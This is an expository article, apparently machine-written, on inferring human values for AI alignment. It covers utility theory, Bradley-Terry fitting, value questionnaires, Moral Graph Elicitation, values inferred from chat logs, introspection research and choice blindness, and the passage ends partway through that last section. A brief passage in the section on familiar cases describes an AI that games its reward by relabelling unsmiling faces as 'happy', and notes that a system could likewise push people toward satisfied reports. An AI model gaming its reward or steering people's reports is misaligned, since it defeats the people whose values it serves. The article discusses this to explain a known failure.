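# Inferring human values from what people say about them, and the problem that reported values may be malformed

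## What a human value function is and what counts as evidence of it

Value inference means working out what a person cares about, and how much, from evidence such as their words and behaviour. Economists and psychologists also attempt it. In artificial intelligence, it is part of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. To serve someone, a system needs some account of what that person values, and the obvious way to get one is to ask. The answer is an introspective report, meaning whatever a person says about their own values, wants or reasons after looking inward. The report may misstate the person's values, or it may accurately state values that fear, deprivation or upbringing have shaped in a way that makes an outsider hesitate to act on them.

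### Why designers want an account of values

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant that answers a teacher's mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The teacher values consistency and has refused such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in the teacher's name. But the teacher would have granted this one, because care for the student outweighs the rule in a case this serious. The assistant made this mistake despite having all the precedents, because it lacked the values that had produced them.

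Mistakes of this kind matter more as systems act with less supervision. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and judged the growing autonomy of AI systems to be one of the most prominent reasons researchers give for working on value alignment. Nobody can anticipate every situation an autonomous system will meet, so designers hope that an account of values will cover the cases their instructions miss. Gabriel (2020) adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that a system that acts much faster than a person can direct it has to decide well by default.

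McKinlay and colleagues reviewed literature up to November 2023 and found reports that people struggle to put their preferences into explicit statements or numbers, and to express their values without using concrete examples. They found no research explicitly aimed at helping people express their preferences or values better.

### Values, goals, preferences and norms

Alignment researchers often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, but McKinlay and colleagues propose separating them by how general they are. Values are the most abstract and guide a person across many situations. Goals apply those values to a particular situation, and preferences are priorities among the options at hand. In the thesis case, fairness and care for students are values, getting this student through the degree without cheating the others is a goal, and granting two more weeks rather than refusing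 is a preference. A norm, such as the department's rule about deadlines, is a standard of conduct that a group expects its members to keep, and the teacher can follow it without valuing it.

Some writers define "value" more narrowly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) takes a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are the criteria a person uses to choose, excluding those that are merely means to something else. Punctuality would then be a value for some people, but not for those who are on time only to keep their jobs.

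The distinction matters because each step from values to preferences loses information. Two teachers may both prefer to grant an extension, one out of care and the other to avoid a formal complaint, but they will treat the next student differently if that student has no means of complaining. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another but leaves out why. They propose modeling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options separately under each relevant value, trades off the results where possible, and then acts. In this model, preferences come out of the second stage, so an observer who sees only preferences has to guess the values that produced them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that preferences bundle values indiscriminately with other signals.

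From here on, "value function" means a ranking or scoring of outcomes by how much a particular person values them. The term has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. There it means the total reward a system can expect to collect from a given state onward, so a chess position has a high value if it tends to lead to wins. The human value function is closer to the reward in reinforcement learning, because it scores the win itself.

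### When numbers can stand for preferences

A scoring of this kind, called a utility function u, represents a person's preferences if u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the person finds B at least as good as A, written A ≼ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A, or both if the person is indifferent. They are transitive if A ≼ B and B ≼ C together imply A ≼ C.

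In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 1,000, because only the order counts. To find out how much more the person likes one city than another, we have to look at choices that involve risk. Suppose the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If the person judges lotteries by their average utility, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

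Now suppose that the same person, asked to compare Amsterdam and Cardiff directly, picks Amsterdam. The numbers would have to satisfy u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A), which is impossible. Such a person can also be exploited. They will swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay a little to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, which leaves them with the city they started with and less money. Philosophers call this the money pump, and many take it to show that rational preferences must be transitive.

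Completeness is harder to defend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person choosing between a democratic country, where they run a severe risk of poverty, and a materially secure one without political freedom. The person may be unable to rank the two, which is different from finding them equal. If they were equal, an extra hundred dollars on either side would decide the choice, and it might not. Assigning one number to each option cannot represent this inability to rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical work that found such gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that utility functions can at best approximate what people prefer.

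Economists who define preference as choice avoid the difficulty. The would-be migrant either boards the plane or stays, so every pair of options gets ranked. But then the numbers only represent what the person did, and they may not have valued it more.

### Four things one might try to recover

Anyone fitting a value function has to decide first what it should represent. Gabriel considers six possible targets for an AI system: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values in the sense of what the system morally ought to do. The last of these raises the question of how to treat many people fairly. For a single person, the list reduces to four candidates: what the person says, what they choose, what they would endorse on reflection, and what is good for them.

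What a person says includes their instructions and their stated preferences, which are the answers they give when no real choice is at stake. Taking their words literally can be disastrous, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food did too. A system that acts on the intention behind the words avoids this problem, but as Gabriel notes, the person may be misinformed or intend harm.

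Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from a person's choices. The data are plentiful, and welfare economists know how to work with them. But they cover only situations that people actually encounter, so they include few emergencies, where mistakes may do the most harm. The same behaviour also fits many different reward functions, which is the central difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. And people choose things that hurt them, through ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect anything they value.

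What a person would endorse on reflection is what they would want if they were informed and reasoned well. Using this as the standard removes many plain errors, but nobody can observe it. The designer has to pass the observed preferences through a corrective filter, and somebody has to choose that filter. Good information also doesn't guarantee sensible ends. A person could have all the facts right and still, as in Gabriel's example, devote their life to counting blades of grass at the expense of their health and everyone around them.

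A person's well-being includes things like health, security, education and relationships. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about which ends are rational. Of the four readings, however, well-being is the furthest from what someone *values*. A person can knowingly give up health or safety for a cause, and a system that scored their outcomes by well-being alone would replace their values with somebody else's idea of a good life.

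Working designers tend to want all of these at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, asks Claude to attend to and balance a user's immediate desires, final goals, "background desiderata", autonomy and well-being. Background desiderata are standards that users might not mention even if someone asked them to spell out their goals, which implies that asking does not recover everything. The document largely leaves Claude to judge how much each of the five should count when they conflict.

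### Why agreement in familiar cases does not settle the choice

In everyday life, we often don't have to choose which sign of a person's values to rely on, because the signs agree. Someone who regrets an evening out will usually say so, avoid repeating it, and on reflection call it a mistake. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that these signs merely happen to agree under familiar conditions. Armstrong compares them to weather indicators in a town that has only bright sun and snowstorms. Barometric pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature measure different things, but in that town any of them can be used to tell which kind of weather it is. When it rains one day, the indicators no longer agree.

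Powerful AI would create new conditions, and people want it to. A world without absolute poverty, for instance, would be very different from the one in which people learned to infer wishes from words and actions. If a person's stated preferences and behaviour conflict in such a world, these methods of inference don't determine which to follow. Choosing between them requires a theory of what human values are.

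Armstrong describes a simpler example of the same failure in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview. An AI system sees pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad", and its reward depends on those labels. As long as the faces and words match, the system doesn't have to distinguish between them. Once it can edit the text, it produces unsmiling faces marked "happy". A system that measured value by verbal reports of satisfaction would have the same incentive to produce the reports without the satisfaction, if it had any influence over what people say.

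The signs of a person's values also fail in ordinary conditions. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose at baseball, so their play did not reveal a wish to win. Nobody expects people to be fully candid about their values in a courtroom. People pay to feel afraid in a cinema, so their fear there does not show that they want to avoid it. Most observers handle such cases easily by using judgement, but Armstrong complains that nobody has turned that judgement into an explicit rule and that people's judgements conflict.

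Using several methods together so that their errors cancel is sensible engineering and may well beat any single method, but it still requires a position on what values are. An average needs weights, and someone who gives words twice the weight of actions has taken such a position. Armstrong's argument is less convincing as a demand for a finished theory before any work begins, because partial progress could still make a system's mistakes rarer, as Armstrong has accepted.

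### What the research literature has chosen

Much of the alignment literature has made the choice without discussing it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% based values on principles. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

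Typically, a language model produces two answers to a prompt, a human rater or another model picks the better one, and training pushes the first model towards answers like those picked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Raters considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and training then reduced their feedback to a single reward signal, so that a deep moral commitment and a passing taste counted in the same way.

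To get these percentages, Smart and colleagues started from four highly cited papers, gathered 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those that treated values as a central concern. All four starting papers are about training models on human feedback, so the sample was bound to lean towards preferences, and 82% is probably too high for alignment research as a whole. The 79% is less affected by this bias, but the scoring behind it is less reliable. Annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, with a kappa of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On preferences versus principles, they agreed about 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. It seems safe to conclude that most papers in this influential part of the field leave values undefined, but the exact share is uncertain.

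### Misreports and malformed values

It does not take extreme conditions for a preference to be a poor guide. Suppose that an AI assistant asks Ruth, who is 38 and has raised three children at home, whether she would like help finding work. She answers that she does not want a career of her own. She turned down a job last year, so her words and her choices agree. Quite different facts could lie behind the answer:

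- Ruth has worked, knows what her friends' jobs are like, and prefers running a household. The report is accurate and there is nothing wrong with the value.
- She wants to work, but her husband reads her messages. She is hiding what she wants.
- She took "career" to mean the sixty-hour weeks her sister complains about. She would happily keep the books for a local shop three mornings a week. Her answer was honest and still gives the wrong idea of what she wants.
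- She gave the answer women in her town are supposed to give, a cultural script, and has never thought about it. There may be no settled value for the report to match.
- She believes, wrongly, that the family would lose its housing if she earned anything. What she values is a secure home, and her answer would change with the facts.
- She applied for forty jobs in her twenties, got none, and slowly stopped wanting one. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to the options a person believes are open to them.
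- A supervisor assaulted her in her first job, and every workplace has repelled her since.

A misreport is a report that doesn't match the value the person holds. Ruth misreports when she hides her wish from her husband or misunderstands the question. A malformed value is one the person does hold, but which, on some accounts, lacks authority because of its origin or content. Possible examples are the want that faded after forty rejections and the aversion that followed the assault. Whether either lacks authority is disputed, and an assistant that assumed so too readily would wrong Ruth if she simply likes her life.

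The two failures need different remedies. A private conversation might bring out the wish that Ruth conceals, and a better question would bring out the bookkeeping. But better questions won't change her answer about the jobs she stopped wanting, because she is already telling the truth. Her choices don't distinguish the cases either, because in all of them she turned down the job and stayed at home.

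## Asking people what they value and fitting a function to the answers

To turn Ruth's answers into a value function, an assistant's designers have to choose a type of question, ask her questions of that type, fit a model to her answers, and check whether the model predicts answers they didn't use to fit it.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made an early case for asking people many questions about what they want, training a machine-learning model on the answers, and having an AI system optimise for whatever that model scores highly. People can't write down the rules behind their values, but they can often say which of two outcomes is better. A model trained on enough of these judgements might learn the same rough grasp of the rules that people have.

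Irving and Askell did not expect people to answer questions about their values reliably, so machine learning was not the only concern. People are biased and lack expert knowledge, and some questions take more reasoning than anyone can do in their head. The right answer can also depend on the community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. If a community expects trustees to return at least half, asking its members what a trustee should return will reveal that norm, but asking what most trustees do return may not.

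Irving and Askell also suspected that asking only "Do you prefer A or B?" mostly collects snap judgements, and that people might answer better if asked which they prefer in light of a particular argument. They favoured a debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough, so they suggested that people play the debaters. In an informal trial, two debaters argued about theoretical computer science, and the lay judge sided with the dishonest debater after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater could not tell that the judge had misunderstood, so never corrected the mistake. For the next trial, they let the judge ask questions.

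### Rating oneself against a portrait

Questionnaires are cheap to run, and everyone gets the same questions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, each a short description of a person to whom something is important, such as being wealthy or caring for nature. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three items measure each of 19 values, which *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* sorts into four groups: openness to change, self-transcendence, self-enhancement and conservation. For instance, self-direction falls under openness to change, and tradition under conservation.

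Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, score each value by averaging a person's three ratings for it, then subtracting that person's average over all 57 items. The subtraction removes the effect of a person's habit of rating everything high or low. If Ruth rates the three items on personal security 5, 5 and 6, those ratings average 5.33, and if her overall average is 4.33, her score for personal security is +1. A neighbour whose overall average is only 3 gets the same score by rating each of those items 4.

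It also removes information about how strongly a person holds their values, leaving only their priorities among them. Because every value has three items, the 19 scores always add up to zero, so someone who cares intensely about everything can get the same profile as someone who cares mildly about everything.

Few instruments of this kind have been tested so widely. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. They could measure 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Reliability here means internal consistency, so people who agree with one item for a value tend to agree with the other two.

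Comparing people from different countries is harder. In 2014, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviewed the evidence on an older 21-item version. Researchers had been able to distinguish only seven values across countries, and even for those, a difference between two countries' averages might not reflect a difference in values. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* calls earlier validation results from China inconsistent.

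Some of the trouble comes from how people read the items. A Korean participant told Yun and colleagues that Koreans tend to pick something in the middle. Another hesitated to say it was important that the country be "secure and stable" because that might sound Republican. A third realized afterwards that she had misread the questions about leadership. Each rating reflects both a value and how the person read the item, and the score does not separate the two.

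### Fitting utilities to paired comparisons

On a rating scale, Ruth can call family, career and status all very important. A paired comparison makes her choose. Her choices will vary from one dilemma to the next, so the model has to predict how often she picks each side. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option A a utility u(A) and sets the probability of picking A over B at

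P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

If the utilities are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. Turning the formula around gives the utility gap from an observed proportion p:

u(A) − u(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose Ruth works through 100 short dilemmas that set family against career and picks family in 80 of them. In another 100, which set career against status, she picks career 70 times. Then

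- u(family) − u(career) = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39
- u(career) − u(status) = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85

Adding the two gaps puts family about 2.23 above status. The model therefore predicts that she will pick family over status 1 / (1 + e^−2.23) ≈ 90% of the time, although nobody has asked her about that pair. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so we could set status to 0, career to 0.85 and family to 2.23, or add ten to all three.

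The model is attractive mainly because it can fill in missing pairs. Schwartz's 19 values form 171 pairs, but 18 well-chosen pairs are enough to place all the values on one scale. Someone still has to write the dilemmas, and *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that this takes a theory of value, because the possible comparisons are endless. To find out whether a person values integrity, we might ask about telling a hurtful truth or keeping a promise under pressure, but we would think of those questions only if we already had an idea of what integrity is.

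### When the prediction fails, and when it succeeds

With two gaps and two observed proportions, the model fits perfectly whatever Ruth says. Her answers to 100 dilemmas about family and status test it. Suppose the model predicted that she would pick family in 90 of them, but she picks it in 60.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since with 100 answers per pair it would move the prediction only between about 83% and 95%. Refitting the model to all three pairs doesn't remove the gap either. The best fit predicts 67% for family over career, 57% for career over status and 73% for family over status, missing each observed figure by 13 points.

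She still ranks the three consistently, preferring family to career, career to status and family to status, so nobody could run a money pump on her. But her choice rates don't fit a single scale on which a wider gap always means a more reliable choice. On such a scale, she would pick family over status at least as often as she picks family over career, which is 80% of the time. Replacing the Bradley-Terry curve with another curve of the same kind would not help.

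So something must differ between the sets of dilemmas. Perhaps "status" meant a job title when the alternative was her career, and her standing among the neighbours when the alternative was her family. In that case the designers should split it into two values. Perhaps the family-status dilemmas were confusing, and she guessed at some of them. Or perhaps she answered the family-career dilemmas as a good mother in her town is supposed to, but had no standard answer to give about status. The designers can't tell from the proportions which of these happened, so they need to reread the dilemmas and ask her about individual answers.

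Suppose instead that she had picked family 90 times, as predicted. Her answers would then be consistent with a single scale, which would help the assistant predict what she will say next. But a woman who recited the ranking her town had taught her, with the same occasional lapses, would also produce 80, 70 and 90, and so get the same utilities and the same excellent fit. Recited answers might even fit better, because a memorised ranking is more consistent than most people's own priorities.

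The model also treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. If Ruth picked family all 100 times, the formula would give an infinite gap, even if her preference was mild but never wavered. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* lists other things comparisons leave out, such as whether the person is speaking for themselves or for the public good, and any wish nobody thought to ask about.

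Developers often use the same formula to train reward models for chatbots, usually on pooled answers from many raters. Pooling makes a figure of 60% even harder to interpret, because it could mean that most raters were unsure, or that 60% were certain of one answer and 40% were certain of the other.

### Letting people answer in their own words

Open questions let people raise things the designer overlooked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analysed the few sentences of instructions that each of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote for an AI model. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and every other value in less than a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to voice unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what the AI should do by default and what it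 should do on request. They could not have expressed that distinction by choosing between two finished answers.

Somebody then has to turn the sentences into data. When two people independently coded a sample, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, and a language model agreed with the human coder about as well. The answers averaged only 40 words and probably reflected whatever came to mind first. An interviewer could have asked each person what they meant by "truthful", but interviewing 1,500 people used to be expensive.

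### Moral Graph Elicitation

Language models have made interviews much cheaper. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute describe Moral Graph Elicitation, which works as follows:

1. The participant picks one of three contentious questions that a user might put to ChatGPT, and writes what it should consider in its reply. In one, a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework.
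2. Many people begin with a slogan or a rule. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule protects, or asks for a story about a time when the participant lived by it. If no story comes, it asks about somebody they admire.
3. The chatbot asks what the participant, or the admired person, pays attention to in making such choices. The paper calls these criteria "attentional policies". The chatbot tries to keep only those that matter for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion would stay.
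4. The chatbot writes these criteria on a "values card" with a title and a short summary, and the participant can ask for changes. If an earlier participant's card already covers the same value, the system offers that card instead.
5. Participants read short stories, written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from the value on one card to the value on another, and say whether that person became wiser. A value is "wiser" in a given context if it makes clear what was really important about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one there.
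6. Where a majority agrees, the system draws an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, then finds the leading values for each context by passing support along chains of arrows.

The cards specify what a person means by "honesty", as a follow-up question might have done for "truthful". One honesty card is about noticing the limits of one's evidence, another is about how the listener might misread one's words, and a third is about whether speaking feels authentic. Three people who all tick "honesty" on a list might each choose a different card.

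The graph can also leave hard comparisons unranked, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives every option a number and therefore ranks every pair. For the parent with the reluctant ten-year-old, participants judged it wiser to spark the child's curiosity than to instil discipline, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the better way to reach it. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since neither is an improved version of the other, so the graph has no arrow between them. This suits people whose preferences are incomplete.

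Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, recruited to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own card next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% thought the placement of their card was fair.

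The 89.1% comes from people rating a card that they had just helped to write and that GPT-4 had put into polished prose. In choice-blindness experiments, people have defended choices they never made, so someone's approval of wording that isn't their own is not strong evidence that it matches what they value. The comparison with a simpler method is more informative, and it suggests that people prefer being interviewed. Two other groups of 300 Americans wrote and voted on short statements instead, and they gave lower ratings on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

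The arrows also have a weakness, because GPT-4 wrote the stories behind them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Reversing the stories, so that a parent gives up on curiosity and discovers discipline, would show how much of the agreement depends on the storytelling.

### Are these values harder to fake?

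Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate" than ordinary statements of value. They say people learn what to pay attention to only by living according to a value, so a rousing speech or social pressure can't easily supply the details. This is plausible, since anyone can claim to value honesty, but a person who has often had to give friends bad news will probably have more to say about how they do it.

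Their evidence is much weaker than the idea. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening answer was, then checked whether participants thought their values cards expressed what they cared about. People who had started with slogans were just as satisfied as everyone else. This shows that the interview didn't put ideological participants off. But someone who had recited a cultural script throughout could also sincerely say that the card expressed what they cared about. The measure is itself an introspective report, so it can't be used to check the others.

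One published interview shows the problem. It began with the answer that had scored as the most ideological on the abortion question, which was that abortion is murder and the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the chatbot asked about one of the participant's own decisions, the participant first quoted the commandment against killing. When asked again, they recalled a pregnancy scare in college, when they would have had an abortion, and said that they had since matured in their faith. The story was supposed to ground the participant's value, but it described a time when they would have acted against it.

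The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it for Christians only, and objected repeatedly that they could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The interview ended with the chatbot thanking them but not revising the card. Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success, and it did draw out more than the slogan. But the card left out the restriction to Christians, which the participant had insisted on most.

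The method also allows participants to get a card for a value they have never acted on. If they can't think of a time when they lived by the value, they may describe somebody they admire instead. And because GPT-4 writes the card, it may supply the telling details that were supposed to come from experience. Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to well-meaning participants and leave deliberate manipulation to later work.

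Researchers could easily test this directly by asking half of the participants to argue for a value they don't hold, then checking whether judges who read the cards can pick them out. If the judges can't, the cards are no harder to fake than a slogan. For now the claim is a reasonable hypothesis, but not one a designer can rely on to catch recited answers.

### "Thick" models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* generalises the idea behind values cards. It calls for "thick" models of value, which include an account of what can count as a value and how values relate to one another. Preference orderings and plain written principles don't include this. A principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. And a phrase like "family values" might express political loyalty or be shorthand for a considered view about child welfare.

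It might seem that an AI could resolve all this by asking follow-up questions. But it would need to know when it had understood the person well enough to stop, and that takes some view of what a value is. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes four ways to supply one:

- Restrict what values can be about, or the form they take. Values cards do this when they exclude criteria that are only means to an end.
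- Require a connection to practice, for example that the person arrived at the value by grappling with a real moral situation.
- Require that the value be useful from many points of view and in many circumstances, as honesty is.
- Require that it improve on another value in the eyes of the person who holds it, for instance by correcting an oversight.

These rules would catch some of the answers Ruth might give. If she says she wants to stay at home because she wrongly believes the family would otherwise lose its housing, the restriction on means would direct the assistant to what she cares about, a secure home. The practice requirement might expose an answer she had only heard from her neighbours.

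The aversion that followed the assault is a harder case. Suppose Ruth says that she pays attention to whether she can leave a room and whether anyone has power over her behind a closed door. She cares about safety for its own sake, has lived by these criteria for years, and finds them useful in many places besides work, so her value easily meets the first three requirements. The fourth gives her a reason to reconsider only if she comes across another value she recognises as wiser. Thick models are therefore better suited to catching misreports than malformed values, although knowing what she pays attention to would at least give the assistant something specific to ask about.

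Somebody also has to write the rules, and the rules can be wrong about people. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives acquiring wealth as an example of a merely instrumental criterion, but some people seem to enjoy being rich for its own sake. The paper describes the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Its main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation, whose three developers are all core contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment*, so the two papers aren't independent support for each other.

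### Inferring values from a month of chat

Yun and colleagues tried to infer people's values without interviewing them. They had 20 people, with an average age of 23, chat with a bot named Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend, and they didn't mention values. Over an average of 24 days, each participant sent about 159 messages about work, food, friends and other topics. A language model then read each person's messages and filled in Schwartz's questionnaire for them, and the researchers compared its ratings with the person's own.

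The two ratings matched exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point of each other 63.6% of the time. Random answers on a six-point scale would match exactly about 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. So the model did better than chance, but not well enough to replace asking people. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought the profile from their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

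Averages like these can make the model look more accurate than it is. On independence of thought, it came within one point of people's own ratings 75% of the time, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.01, so the agreement was hardly better than chance. Probably most participants rated those items high, and the model could get close by rating everyone high. It did best on humility, with a kappa of 0.48.

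The model's answers were also about as consistent as the participants'. The median internal reliability across the 19 values was 0.78 for the model and 0.72 for the participants, where 1 means that the items for a value move together perfectly. Evidently, a respondent can answer the questionnaire this consistently without holding the values in question.

In another part of the study, language models answered questions about wealth, community and personal matters as if they were each participant. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing what it was based on. On a rescaled range from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), ratings averaged 77% for answers based on the chats, 73% for answers based only on the 19 questionnaire scores, and 51% for answers based on random values. Participants were judging style as well as substance, which should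 have favoured the chats. Even so, answers based on a questionnaire that takes about twenty minutes scored nearly as high as answers based on a month of conversation.

The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that it inherited this bias from its training data. Their results suggest another possible cause, since only 6% of the topics extracted from the chats fell under culture, and the model sometimes treated a value as unimportant because the participant hadn't mentioned it. One participant had rated the security of society 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading the model's explanation, he began to agree with it. Another participant had rated being wealthy a 5, but the model gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

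The two causes call for different remedies, so it matters which is the main one. If the model assumes that people who don't mention tradition don't value it, the assistant can ask them about it. If the bias comes from training, asking may not be enough, because the model could also give the answer too little weight. A study of twenty young people can't show which cause is the main one, and Yun and colleagues note that their sample probably included too few people with traditional or security-minded values. Ruth may well hold such values. An assistant with this bias would judge her to be more eager for independence than she is, and might then conclude that her contentment at home was only a script.

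## Checking whether a report reflects a stable value

Before an assistant discounts what Ruth says about staying at home, it should find out whether she would give the same answer if asked next week, in different words, or without her husband in the room. These checks can show that she misreported her value, but they can't show whether the value itself is malformed.

Misreports have at least four causes. People may not know what moved them to a choice, so they give a reason that sounds right. They may have had no opinion until asked, and formed one on the spot. They may give a generous answer to a hypothetical question because they won't have to act on it. They may also say whatever will please the listener or keep themselves out of trouble.

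### Not knowing one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

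Their explanation is that people don't observe the process behind a judgement but work out afterwards what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. In another of their experiments, participants made four judgements about a person and reported how much various facts had influenced each one. Observers who had only a general description of the situation guessed almost the same influences, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about what affected judgements of intelligence but wrong about what affected how much participants liked the person.

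These results are easy to overinterpret. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They also say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection. On this view, the shoppers may have known how they decided even though they missed a cause.

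There is also newer evidence that people can report their reasons well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such participants from all three studies lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy identified the weights less accurately than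 the participant did. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed comparison with observers as the test of real self-awareness, so this result counts against their more sweeping conclusions.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues showed participants every attribute, and each was a sensible reason for a choice. Hardly anyone thinks of the position of stockings on a table as a reason to like them. So Ruth can probably report how she weighs pay against hours, but she may not notice that an assistant always listed "stay at home" last.

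Mistaken reasons for a preference do little harm if the assistant only needs to know what someone prefers now. They matter more for methods that build on reasons, such as values cards. If Ruth says she stays at home for the children but mainly dislikes having a boss, the assistant will be wrong about what she wants after the children leave home.

### Endorsing the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some statements were general principles, and others came from current Swedish debates, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers. By then, a slip of paper with the original statements had stuck to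 the back of the clipboard, revealing a page where two of the statements had the opposite meaning. The ratings had not changed, so someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

Participants corrected slightly less than half of these reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original rating in at least one case. Participants caught reversals more often when their original rating was stronger, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who said their moral opinions were strong in general did no better than the rest.

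Psychologists call this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that people who miss a reversal had no real attitude to begin with, because that would mean half of Swedes have no views on the most visible moral issues of the day. They are just as reluctant to blame the rating scale, since participants often defended the reversed position convincingly.

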